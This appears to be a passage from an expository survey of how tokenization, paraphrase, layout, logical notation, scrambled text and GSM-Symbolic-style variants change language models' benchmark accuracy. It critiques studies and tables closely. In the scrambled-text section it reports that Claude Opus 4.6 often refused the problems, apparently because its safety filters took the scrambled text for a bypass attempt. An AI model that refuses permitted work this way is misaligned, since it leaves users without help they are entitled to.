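The researchers ignored commas when scoring and accepted a response if any number in it was correct, so formatting explains few of the failures. Most errors were of two kinds.

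In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched those of a shifted sum. About 0.002% of random answers would meet this criterion.

A close-carry error happens when a column adds to 9 and the model carries anyway, or when it adds to 10 and the model fails to carry. For example, the model might answer 39 instead of 29 for 10 + 19, or 20 instead of 30 for 11 + 19.

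| Model | Errors of these two kinds (%) | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | 3 places | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 3 places | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | Varied in direction | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 1 place | 1 |

The sizes of the shifts are good evidence that tokens affect the calculation. The shifts tended to be three places in models that read three digits at a time and one place in models that read one digit at a time, so the models seem to have been off by a whole token.

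GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. Longer numbers are usually harder to add, because each extra column is another chance to make a mistake. But 60 digits divide into twenty full three-digit tokens, while 59 digits leave one token with only two digits.

This differs slightly from the effect that Singh and Strouse found. When two random numbers have the same length, their sum is one digit longer about 60% of the time, whether or not that length is divisible by three. If digits are grouped in threes from the left, the groups in a longer sum never line up with those in the numbers being added. GPT-5's extra difficulty seems to come from incomplete groups in the numbers being added.

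Reading one digit at a time avoids incomplete groups, but the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. This is possibly because they have to keep track of 100 positions in a 100-digit number, instead of 34.

### What the errors suggest about the method

There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so no model could have memorised their sums. To get most digits right, a model must have some procedure it can apply across many columns. The errors also resemble failures to line up the numbers or carry correctly in ordinary column addition.

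But the column adder in the earlier toy example is right at every length because each step always works. These models' steps are less reliable. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors were often roughly independent of each other. If a model makes an error on each close carry with probability p, its chance of getting n of them right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has around 20. With a 1% error rate on each, a model would get all 20 right 82% of the time. So a procedure that is nearly perfect in each column can still fail often on long numbers. The formula fits Gemma 3 27B well, but several models made fewer errors than it predicts at the last close carry.

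Carry errors are concentrated around column totals of 9 and 10. A solver that added each column exactly would have no special difficulty with these totals, but one that only estimated whether the digits to the right would produce a carry would make most of its mistakes there. Models write an answer from left to right, so they have to predict a carry before writing the digits of the columns that produce it. The errors suggest that they sometimes estimate these carries, though outputs alone cannot identify the method.

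Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run short programs removed most of its errors. The rest occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. This is a practical solution, but the program does the addition, so success with code is little evidence of whether the model itself has a reliable method.

### The same text with different tokens

Adding commas changes the text as well as the tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, avoided this by giving models the same text split into tokens in different ways. A model's tokenizer normally splits a word in only one way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. For example, "cat" might be a single token, "c" followed by "at", or three separate letters.

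Cutting the same text into different tokens changes nothing that a person reading it would see. This makes it one of the purest answer-preserving rewrites, because it cannot introduce a misleading word or alter the problem by accident. Zheng and colleagues cut the text either at random or into single characters, and compared models' accuracy on 20 benchmarks with their accuracy when the same text was cut into the usual tokens. The table shows how much of their original performance the models kept on average.

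| Model | Random cuts (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Some of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, which can make retention look better than it is. A model that falls from 80% to guessing among four options still keeps 31% of its score. But all three models kept slightly more of their performance on short-answer questions, where guessing rarely works, so guessing does not explain the result. These averages may still hide answers that changed from right to wrong and others that changed from wrong to right.

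On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics word problems, cutting the text into tokens at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6.1 points, Llama's by 11.7 and OLMo's by 23.1.

Unusual tokens can also help. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 36.5% when digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right. The text had no commas or other separators in either case, so the token boundaries caused the difference. Splitting text into characters also raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% at identifying what a piece of code does.

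Llama could therefore solve many of these additions, even though it failed them with its usual tokens. Those failures are evidence that its method depends on how the numbers are presented, but poor evidence that it has no method for adding ten-digit numbers.

### Where the robustness comes from

Models first learn to continue text and then usually go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and suitable responses. Zheng and colleagues found that only after instruction tuning could models write sensible answers to text split into tokens in unusual ways. Before this training, a model asked for a recipe produced words such as "aam", "glade" and "haviin".

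To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers tuned a small Llama model in several ways. The model learned to respond fluently when the training text clearly marked where the request ended and the response began. Without those markers, its spelling score (the share of its words found in a list of common English words) fell from 0.79 to 0.07. Adding the markers to ordinary passages without requests didn't make the model as robust.

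Even before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B could usually read oddly cut words. When asked to repeat one, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% after tuning. But both versions were close to chance at telling such words from real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions perceive the text as misspelled, and that the untuned model continues it in the same style while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently.

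This matters for any test in unfamiliar notation, because a model can interpret a question correctly and still give a nonsensical answer by imitating the question's strange appearance.

### Robustness differs across languages

Zheng and colleagues' main tests were in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the approach to 27 languages and six tasks. When text was cut into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its usual score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. English was among the more stable languages.

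The drop tended to be larger for languages that the models already cut into many pieces. Longer token sequences could have caused this, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tried unusual cuts that changed the number of tokens by at most 5%. Most of the drop remained, which suggests that where the cuts fall matters, as well as how many there are.

Cutting the text into tokens at random lowered performance on mathematics word problems by 27.5% for Llama, 19.9% for Qwen and 7.9% for Gemma. Larger versions of Qwen3 were somewhat less sensitive. Performance on these problems fell by 21.1% for the version with 4 billion parameters and 16.2% for the one with 14 billion, although the two did about equally well with the usual tokens.

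The main comparison left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Splitting them further would have barely changed the model's input, so a small drop in performance would not have shown that the model was robust.

Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B on English questions cut into tokens in many different ways. The most effective method raised average accuracy across languages from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random cuts. The training did not make the model less sensitive, although they describe it as a way to do so. The relative loss from random cuts was 8.5% before training and 8.6% afterwards.

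### Token size changes what a model has to do

Tokenization affects a model's output as well as its input. A model that writes 578 as one token must determine all three digits at once, while a model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens can determine them one at a time. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that the two models have been trained on different tasks, even if their training data contained the same sums.

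They tested this by training small networks to add three-digit numbers written in reverse, so that the digits came in the order in which people normally add them. The design varied the tokens in the question and the answer separately. The table shows average accuracy for the five best training runs of each kind:

| Question | Answer | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100.0 |
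| Whole numbers | Separate digits | 98.6 |
| Separate digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens determine how easily a network learns. Their training curves support this, because networks that wrote separate digits learned quickly and reliably however the question was split into tokens. The table supports it less clearly. Among the best runs, separate digits in either the question or the answer were enough to reach nearly 99% accuracy, so the question's tokens also mattered for final accuracy.

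This result makes large models harder to compare. In a survey of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, Baeumel and colleagues found that only about 10% reported how the models split numbers into tokens, while 69% compared models with different token sizes without saying so. If one model does better than another in such a comparison, part of the difference may come from its tokens and their effect on what it had to learn in training.

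### Newer models and longer reasoning

Long addition has become much easier for the strongest models since *AI-rithmetic*. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 problems, which included sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. It had not run out of tokens, and the wrong answers looked like the right ones. The numbers varied in length but not in notation, so the results do not show whether the model would do as well with Tamil or Balinese numerals.

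More reasoning helps mainly with long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Raising its reasoning level from minimal to high increased accuracy on longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but used about 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. The study's exact figures need some caution, because it also reports that Gemini 3 scored only 26.4% on a set of school word problems at the minimal level, which is implausibly low and may reflect a problem with the prompts or scoring.

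The format of a model's answer may matter little when the model has reasoned at length first. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models for counts in ordinary digits, in words and in digits separated by spaces. The format did not consistently change how high the models could count. When counting past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a number exactly 100 too low, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 or "1 9 9" for 299. The same error appeared in every format, so it must have arisen during the count, before the model wrote its answer.

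## Do rewording, layout and formal notation change the outcome?

Most of a problem's text is ordinary language, which people can reword, lay out differently or translate into formal logic. These changes range from replacing a word with a synonym to scrambling the text so thoroughly that a solver has to restore it before starting on the problem.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a language model to rewrite three benchmarks in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for example from active to passive voice. These are the average drops for 23 models:

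| Benchmark | Task | Synonyms | New sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Advice on clinical cases, scored out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

An older study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), also found that words mattered more than structure. It compared the probability scores that early models assigned to different versions of a sentence. The scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.93 between active and passive versions, but at only 0.27 to 0.56 between versions with closely related words. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since rarer words make a sentence less probable even if its meaning stays the same.

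Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract competence, but their example shows how a synonym can alter a question. The original asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewrite changes that answer to "Ladder of necessities" and one of the wrong options from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of theories, so a student who knows the material could still hesitate over the new versions.

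Larger models lost more points on MMLU (r = 0.84) but tended to lose fewer on SQuAD and AMEGA. The MMLU correlation partly reflects guessing. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, so it could drop only 0.7 points before reaching the 25% expected by chance. The large gpt-oss-120b lost 16% of its points above chance, while the small Llama 3.2 3B lost 21%.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU, but the models' ranking there hardly changed. That would happen if the new words made some questions harder for every model. Rankings on SQuAD and AMEGA were less stable, and in the worst case about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order. Some of those models had nearly equal original scores, so a few swaps are unsurprising.

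### Paraphrases and typing errors in mathematics

Paraphrasing a problem can raise or lower a model's success rate. In *Paraphrase and Solve* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 paraphrased problems from GSM8K and attempted each version 40 times. Its success rate on one problem rose from 5% to 100% after paraphrasing. Of the paraphrases, 11.7% raised the success rate by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points.

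The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the wording had no effect, a gap this large between two sets of 40 attempts would appear less than 3% of the time. But GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as only approximately equivalent, so some may have clarified the problem or changed it.

Zhou and colleagues also used paraphrases to improve accuracy. They had GPT-3.5 attempt each of 300 problems 40 times and took the most common answer. This solved 76.3% of the problems when every attempt used the original wording, and 79.3% when the attempts were split evenly across eight paraphrases. The gain was small, but accuracy also rose on three other mathematics benchmarks. Forty attempts at a single paraphrase solved only 72.2%, so the benefit came from combining several wordings. Some of the model's errors must have been specific to one wording, and voting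 across wordings removed them.

Typing errors can lower accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 GSM8K problems. With written reasoning, the model solved 90% of the clean problems but 70% of those with swapped letters, a drop too large to be chance. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the clean problems from 42% to 90%, but evidently did not let the model repair all the damaged text.

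### Layout and the answer-extraction objection

Changing a prompt's layout can change a model's accuracy, although it should matter even less than rewording because every word stays in place. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to separators and label styles moved accuracy by up to 76 points. That is the most extreme case, and the models tested are now old, but the study made sensitivity to prompt layout a standard concern.

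Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from scoring. In many multiple-choice tests, software picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. In other tests, software searches the response for an answer in a fixed format and may miss a correct one phrased differently.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, which varied the instructions and the format of the options. They scored the answers by the usual fixed rules and then with an AI judge that compared their meaning with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the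 judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

The next table shows how well the models' rankings agreed from one template to another. A value of 1 means that they agreed completely.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
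| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the first three benchmarks, the comparison changes both the scoring method and the type of output scored. The fixed rules used option probabilities, while the judge read the models' written answers, and writing an answer may itself make a model more stable. On MATH, both methods scored written answers. The fixed rules could recognise equivalent expressions there and did as well as the judge, which supports the claim that good scoring removes much of the apparent instability.

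An average score can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on 68% for MATH and only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models generated answers without random sampling, so the templates caused the changes between right and wrong on the other questions, although some may reflect near ties between two answers.

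Later data also partly support the objection. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers by exact match and by similarity of meaning. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the exact-match score by an average of 4.2 points and the similarity score by 1.8. The two scales are not directly comparable, but exact matching probably accounts for some of the loss but not all of it.

### Equivalent statements in logic

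Rewriting a problem in a logically equivalent form can preserve the answer but make the solver do more work. For example, "if the alarm rings, the door locks" is equivalent to "the alarm never rings without the door locking". Given that the alarm is ringing, a reader can conclude from either statement that the door locks, but the second takes slightly longer to work out.

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a benchmark of such rewrites. Its 1,108 questions cover formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions. Some rewrites describe relatives through indirect chains of relationships, and others change the frame of reference for directions. Performance dropped by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model with built-in written reasoning.

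Borah and colleagues conclude that models process questions without deep understanding. But a longer chain of relatives requires more inferences, and a new frame of reference requires a conversion. Even a solver with an abstract skill could make more mistakes because of these extra steps. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the rewrites with ordinary questions that need the same number of steps.

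### One concept, several symbols

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, identified a more specific cause of failure. In their experiments, a language model only translates a problem into formal logic. A conventional program called a solver then does the deduction. The researchers varied the wording of repeated concepts, in a benchmark called SoLT. A model might translate two sentences like this:

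- Every student has a library card: ∀x (Student(x) → HasCard(x))
- Mia is a pupil: Pupil(mia)

Here ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if ... then". Nothing connects Pupil with Student, so the solver cannot conclude that Mia has a card. The original problems use the same word throughout, so they do not expose this weakness.

Li and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from 51% to 24%. Their detailed results show higher scores but similarly large drops. The following averages cover six tasks, and the last column shows accuracy when the model also kept a table that matched each concept to a single symbol:

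| Model | Original (%) | Varied wording (%) | Varied wording, with table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 57 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 49 | 80 |

Telling the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, did not help significantly. Keeping the table recovered between 55% and 83% of the loss. GPT-3.5 also improved at addition when it first wrote out the numbers with commas. In both cases, the model could make the conversion but often didn't unless the prompt made it a separate step.

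Since the solver did all the deduction, these failures are not evidence about whether the models can reason. Some of the separate symbols may also not be errors, because "student" and "pupil" are not always interchangeable, and a cautious logician might want a premise that connects them. However, human raters judged the rewrites nearly equivalent to the originals, with average scores of 4.3 to 4.9 out of 5.

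### English compared with formal notations

If a problem is already in formal logic, the solver doesn't have to decide which words mean the same thing. Here is one syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from premises, in English and in first-order logic:

| | English | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Every square is four-sided. | ∀x (Square(x) → FourSided(x)) |
| Premise | Everything four-sided is a shape. | ∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x)) |
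| Conclusion | Every square is a shape. | ∀x (Square(x) → Shape(x)) |

Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model, Flan-T5-large, to judge whether syllogisms were valid. They trained a separate copy for each notation and tested it on 191 syllogisms. They first trained some copies on FOLIO, another set of logic problems. Guessing would get about 50% of the answers right.

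| Notation | Without FOLIO (%) | With FOLIO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 93 |
| English and first-order logic together | 89 | 91 |
| CLIF, which uses words such as "implies" | 66 | 80 |
| First-order logic | 61 | 66 |
| TFL+, which uses plus and minus signs | 59 | 58 |

Flan-T5-large may have done worse in formal notation because it had less practice with it. The model had already seen a great deal of English, but the researchers had only about a thousand syllogisms for training and validation. Extra training raised accuracy in CLIF by 14 points, which fits this explanation, but did not help with TFL+. Translation errors may also have contributed, because ChatGPT produced the formal versions and the researchers checked only a fifth of those in the training set, though they checked the whole test set.

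A companion study, *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026), tested small models without training them on the notations. Gemma 2 2B did slightly better in some formal notations than in English, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because many of its scores were close to or below the one-third expected from guessing. Most of Llama 3.2 3B's scores were far lower, possibly because it did not give answers in the required format.

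The paper's example of TFL+ shows another possible problem. In first-order logic, the statement is that anyone who has flu has influenza. The TFL+ version, as printed, is −(+H0−+H0), which uses H0 for both having flu and having influenza. If the conversion software gives different terms the same symbol elsewhere, some problems no longer contain the information needed to solve them.

### Negation or a habit of saying yes?

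Hasan and colleagues, whose questions about probability showed that many models favour one answer, also measured how much negation hurts. They compared valid and invalid inferences, each with a plain question ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"). These are the accuracies of two models:

| Inference and question | Right answer | Gemma 4 31B (%) | Qwen3 0.6B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
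| Valid, plain | Yes | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Valid, negated | No | 76.1 | 16.0 |
| Invalid, plain | No | 98.0 | 3.0 |
| Invalid, negated | Yes | 37.2 | 87.8 |

Answer bias is a model's average accuracy when the correct answer is yes, minus its average accuracy when the correct answer is no. For Qwen3 0.6B it is 84 points, because the model nearly always answers yes. Sensitivity to negation is the average accuracy on plain questions minus the average on negated ones, and for Qwen3 it is almost zero. Gemma 4 31B has a weaker bias, 20 points towards no, but negation lowers its accuracy by 41 points. A test with only valid inferences would make Qwen3 look very sensitive to negation, even though its answers mostly don't depend on the question.

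The form of the negation made a large difference. The 29 models averaged 52.3% on questions that began "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", but 33.6% on questions that began "Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

These drops probably have more to do with ambiguous English than with faulty logic. People often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect agreement, so "yes" usually means that the statement is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but score "yes" as a claim that the statement is not correct. If we reverse the scoring for these questions, Sonnet 4.6 gets about 82% and Opus 4.7 about 79%, close to their scores on the unambiguous forms. Both models seem to have understood the questions in the ordinary conversational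 way.

The ambiguity does not explain why most of the models do poorly. On plain questions alone, only 10 of the 29 do better than chance on both valid and invalid inferences. Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

Another of their rewrites changes the problem by accident. In the first version, Savir will probably be at a party, and so will Ashwin. It does not follow that both will probably be there, because two things can each be probable without being probable together. Sonnet 4.6 rejected this kind of inference 96% of the time. In the second version, Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the question is whether he will probably do both. Sonnet rejected that inference only 56% of the time. But if the presentation is at the event, he must attend to give it, so the inference is valid.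 Sonnet may have been making that sensible assumption, which the scoring did not allow for.

### Scrambled text that a model must restore

The strongest changes leave a problem unreadable until the solver decodes it. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied more than a dozen text changes to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. A program made the changes by fixed rules, and the prompt explained the rule for each one. The models had to restore the problem before solving it. Some changes require much more work than others:

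| Change | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|
| Add "not not" before numbers and adjectives | Ignore the double negatives |
| Reverse the order of the sentences | Read the sentences from last to first |
| Define new meanings, such as "most" for "least" | Look up each changed word |
| Reverse the letters of every word | Rebuild every word |
| Alternate the characters of two problems | Pick out every other character |
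| Write the text along a winding path in a grid | Follow the path one character at a time |

The first two mostly change how a problem looks. The last three preserve the answer but add a long decoding task. All the models handled word substitutions relatively well, but the open models did much worse on reversed text and grids.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most robust, with average drops of 7% and 10%. Qwen3-30B dropped by 47% and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B by 55%. When the characters of two problems alternated, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of them.

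Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 41.7%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suggest that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Those refusals are failures in practice, but they are not evidence about the model's mathematical skill.

Two of the grids show how much the decoding can matter. Here is "FIND 12 + 30" in both, with dots for spaces:

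| | Horizontal path | Vertical path |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | FIND | F120 |
| Row 2 | .21. | I..3 |
| Row 3 | +.30 | ND+. |

In the horizontal version, the solver reads the first row from left to right, the second from right to left and the third from left to right. In the vertical version, the solver reads down the first column, up the second and so on. The horizontal version keeps whole words together in every other row, but the vertical one breaks up nearly all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the problems with horizontal paths and 65% with vertical ones. Qwen3-30B solved 16% of the horizontal problems and about 1% of the vertical ones.

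The mathematics is the same in both grids, so Gemini's extra failures must come from decoding or from its effects on later reasoning. Rare copying errors could be enough to cause these failures. A model that restored each character correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 400-character problem perfectly only 67% of the time.

The output limit may also have affected the results. Models could write up to 32,000 tokens, including those used to decode the problem. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used an average of about 27,000 tokens and solved none, so it may often have reached the limit.

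Golikov and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' reasoning is overfit to standard text. To separate reasoning from decoding, they asked models to solve several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. Accuracy declined for Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open models, which suggests that earlier work in a response can interfere with later work. Long decoding might interfere in the same way, but the experiment did not test this because it contained no scrambled text. A more direct control would have each model write out the restored problem, then compare accuracy on correctly restored problems with accuracy on the originals.

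## Did GSM-Symbolic show that models match patterns instead of reasoning?

The best-known study of rewritten problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It uses no scrambled text, so difficulty decoding the text cannot explain its results. The researchers, most of them at Apple, made new versions of 100 school word problems from GSM8K and gave them to 25 models. Most of the models did worse than on the originals. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

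### One template, fifty variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged their 5,000 variants as 50 test sets, each with one variant from every template. The templates also set conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. In one problem, a woman buys her nephew a tube of bouncy balls, and the solver has to work out how many were in it:

| | Original | One variant |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 71 |
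| Stuffed animals | 8 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 30 |
| All toys, including the balls | 62 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 90 |

GSM-Symbolic makes three main claims. Models' scores vary from one test set to another, even if only the names change. Scores fall when the numbers change, and they fall much further when a problem contains an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

Of these changes, only replacing the names is sure to preserve the answer. New numbers make a new problem, and an added clause preserves the answer only if it is irrelevant, which is harder to establish than it seems.

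### How much scores vary

When only the names changed, models' scores on the original problems were fairly close to the middle of their 50 new scores, so renaming had little effect on average. Other studies of school mathematics also found small effects from renaming. Mirzadeh and colleagues still found the remaining variation "striking and concerning", because they would not expect it from a pupil who understood the problems.

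When names and numbers both changed, the gap between the best and worst of the 50 scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that such gaps are unsurprising. If a model solves each of 100 problems with probability p, the standard deviation of its score, in points, is

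10 √(p(1 − p)).

Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%, and for that average the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was only 3.0 points, and 50 scores with that spread typically cover about 13 points.

The variation is still somewhat informative. All the models except two from OpenAI generated text without randomness, so a model that solved one variant of a template but failed another was probably reacting to the new names or numbers. A standard deviation of 3.0 points implies that a model would solve one variant and fail the other in about 18% of pairs. For GPT-4o, the figure is about 7%. But these failures could be arithmetic slips rather than signs of a wrong method.

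Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. Adding two conditions lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 88.3% to 63.4% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, but did not lower o1-preview's. Extra steps give any fallible solver more chances to make a mistake, so these drops are weak evidence of pattern matching.

### Larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers did not increase significantly in the variants, but Długosz and colleagues compared the variants with the original problems and found a clear shift towards larger numbers. For example, the template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that it therefore cannot produce the original total of 62 or the original answer of 14.

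To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a number load,

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where the sum covers every whole number n that the problem writes in digits. An extra digit adds about 1. For the toy problem, the loads are

original: log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.14

variant: log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 ≈ 7.38.

For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit of load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74. The variant's load is 2.24 higher, which multiplies the odds by about 0.51, so a 90% chance of solving the original would become about an 82% chance of solving the variant. The measure is rough, since it gives 100 a slightly higher load than 97 even though 100 is easier to calculate with.

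Mirzadeh and colleagues considered arithmetic errors and thought them unimportant. They checked the calculations in solutions by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But in a solution with four calculations, those rates give a 4.3% and a 6.6% chance of at least one error, a difference of 2.3 points. The model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points in the original paper and by 3.4 when Długosz and colleagues reran the test, so arithmetic errors could explain a substantial part of the drop.

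### Which drops hold up?

Ivanova and colleagues tested the published results and found a significant difference between originals and variants for only 4 of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variants and one did better.

Two of those four results probably come from an error in the published table. It gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same accuracy on the variants, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although the first had solved 50% of the originals and the second 33%. Both versions of Llama 3 8B are listed at 74.6%. In all, five pairs of models share a result, which is very unlikely if each model answered the 5,000 questions separately. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma 7B, it solved 48.0% of the originals and 47.7% of the variants, a drop of 0.3 points instead of the reported 24. In their run, the untuned Llama 3 8B dropped 8 points instead of gaining the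 reported 14.

The rerun covered 20 open models, and the eight with significant changes all did worse on the variants. This table shows their accuracy and the odds ratio for variants compared with originals, before and after allowing for number load. Names ending in "it" or "Instruct" are instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Allowing for number load | Still significant? |
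|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

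After controlling for number load, four of the eight drops are no longer statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues treat number load as a partial or full explanation in several cases, but the odds ratios support only a partial one. For gemma-2b, the drop lost significance even though the ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. On the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses, number load accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini, 40% in Mistral, a fifth in three other models and almost nothing in the remaining three.

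Only phi-2's drop remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. But each model answered only 100 originals, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B's drop of 7.1 points was not significant, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. These results are not independent, since many of the models are related and all of them answered the same originals, but a modest general drop is more plausible than none.

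Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples, one listed the known and unknown quantities under headings, and two asked for a short Python program. Five models had no significant drop with any of these prompts. The drop for gemma-2-9b, for instance, shrank from 7.9 points to between 0.1 and 5.5. The drops would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the researchers had chosen these models for their large drops.

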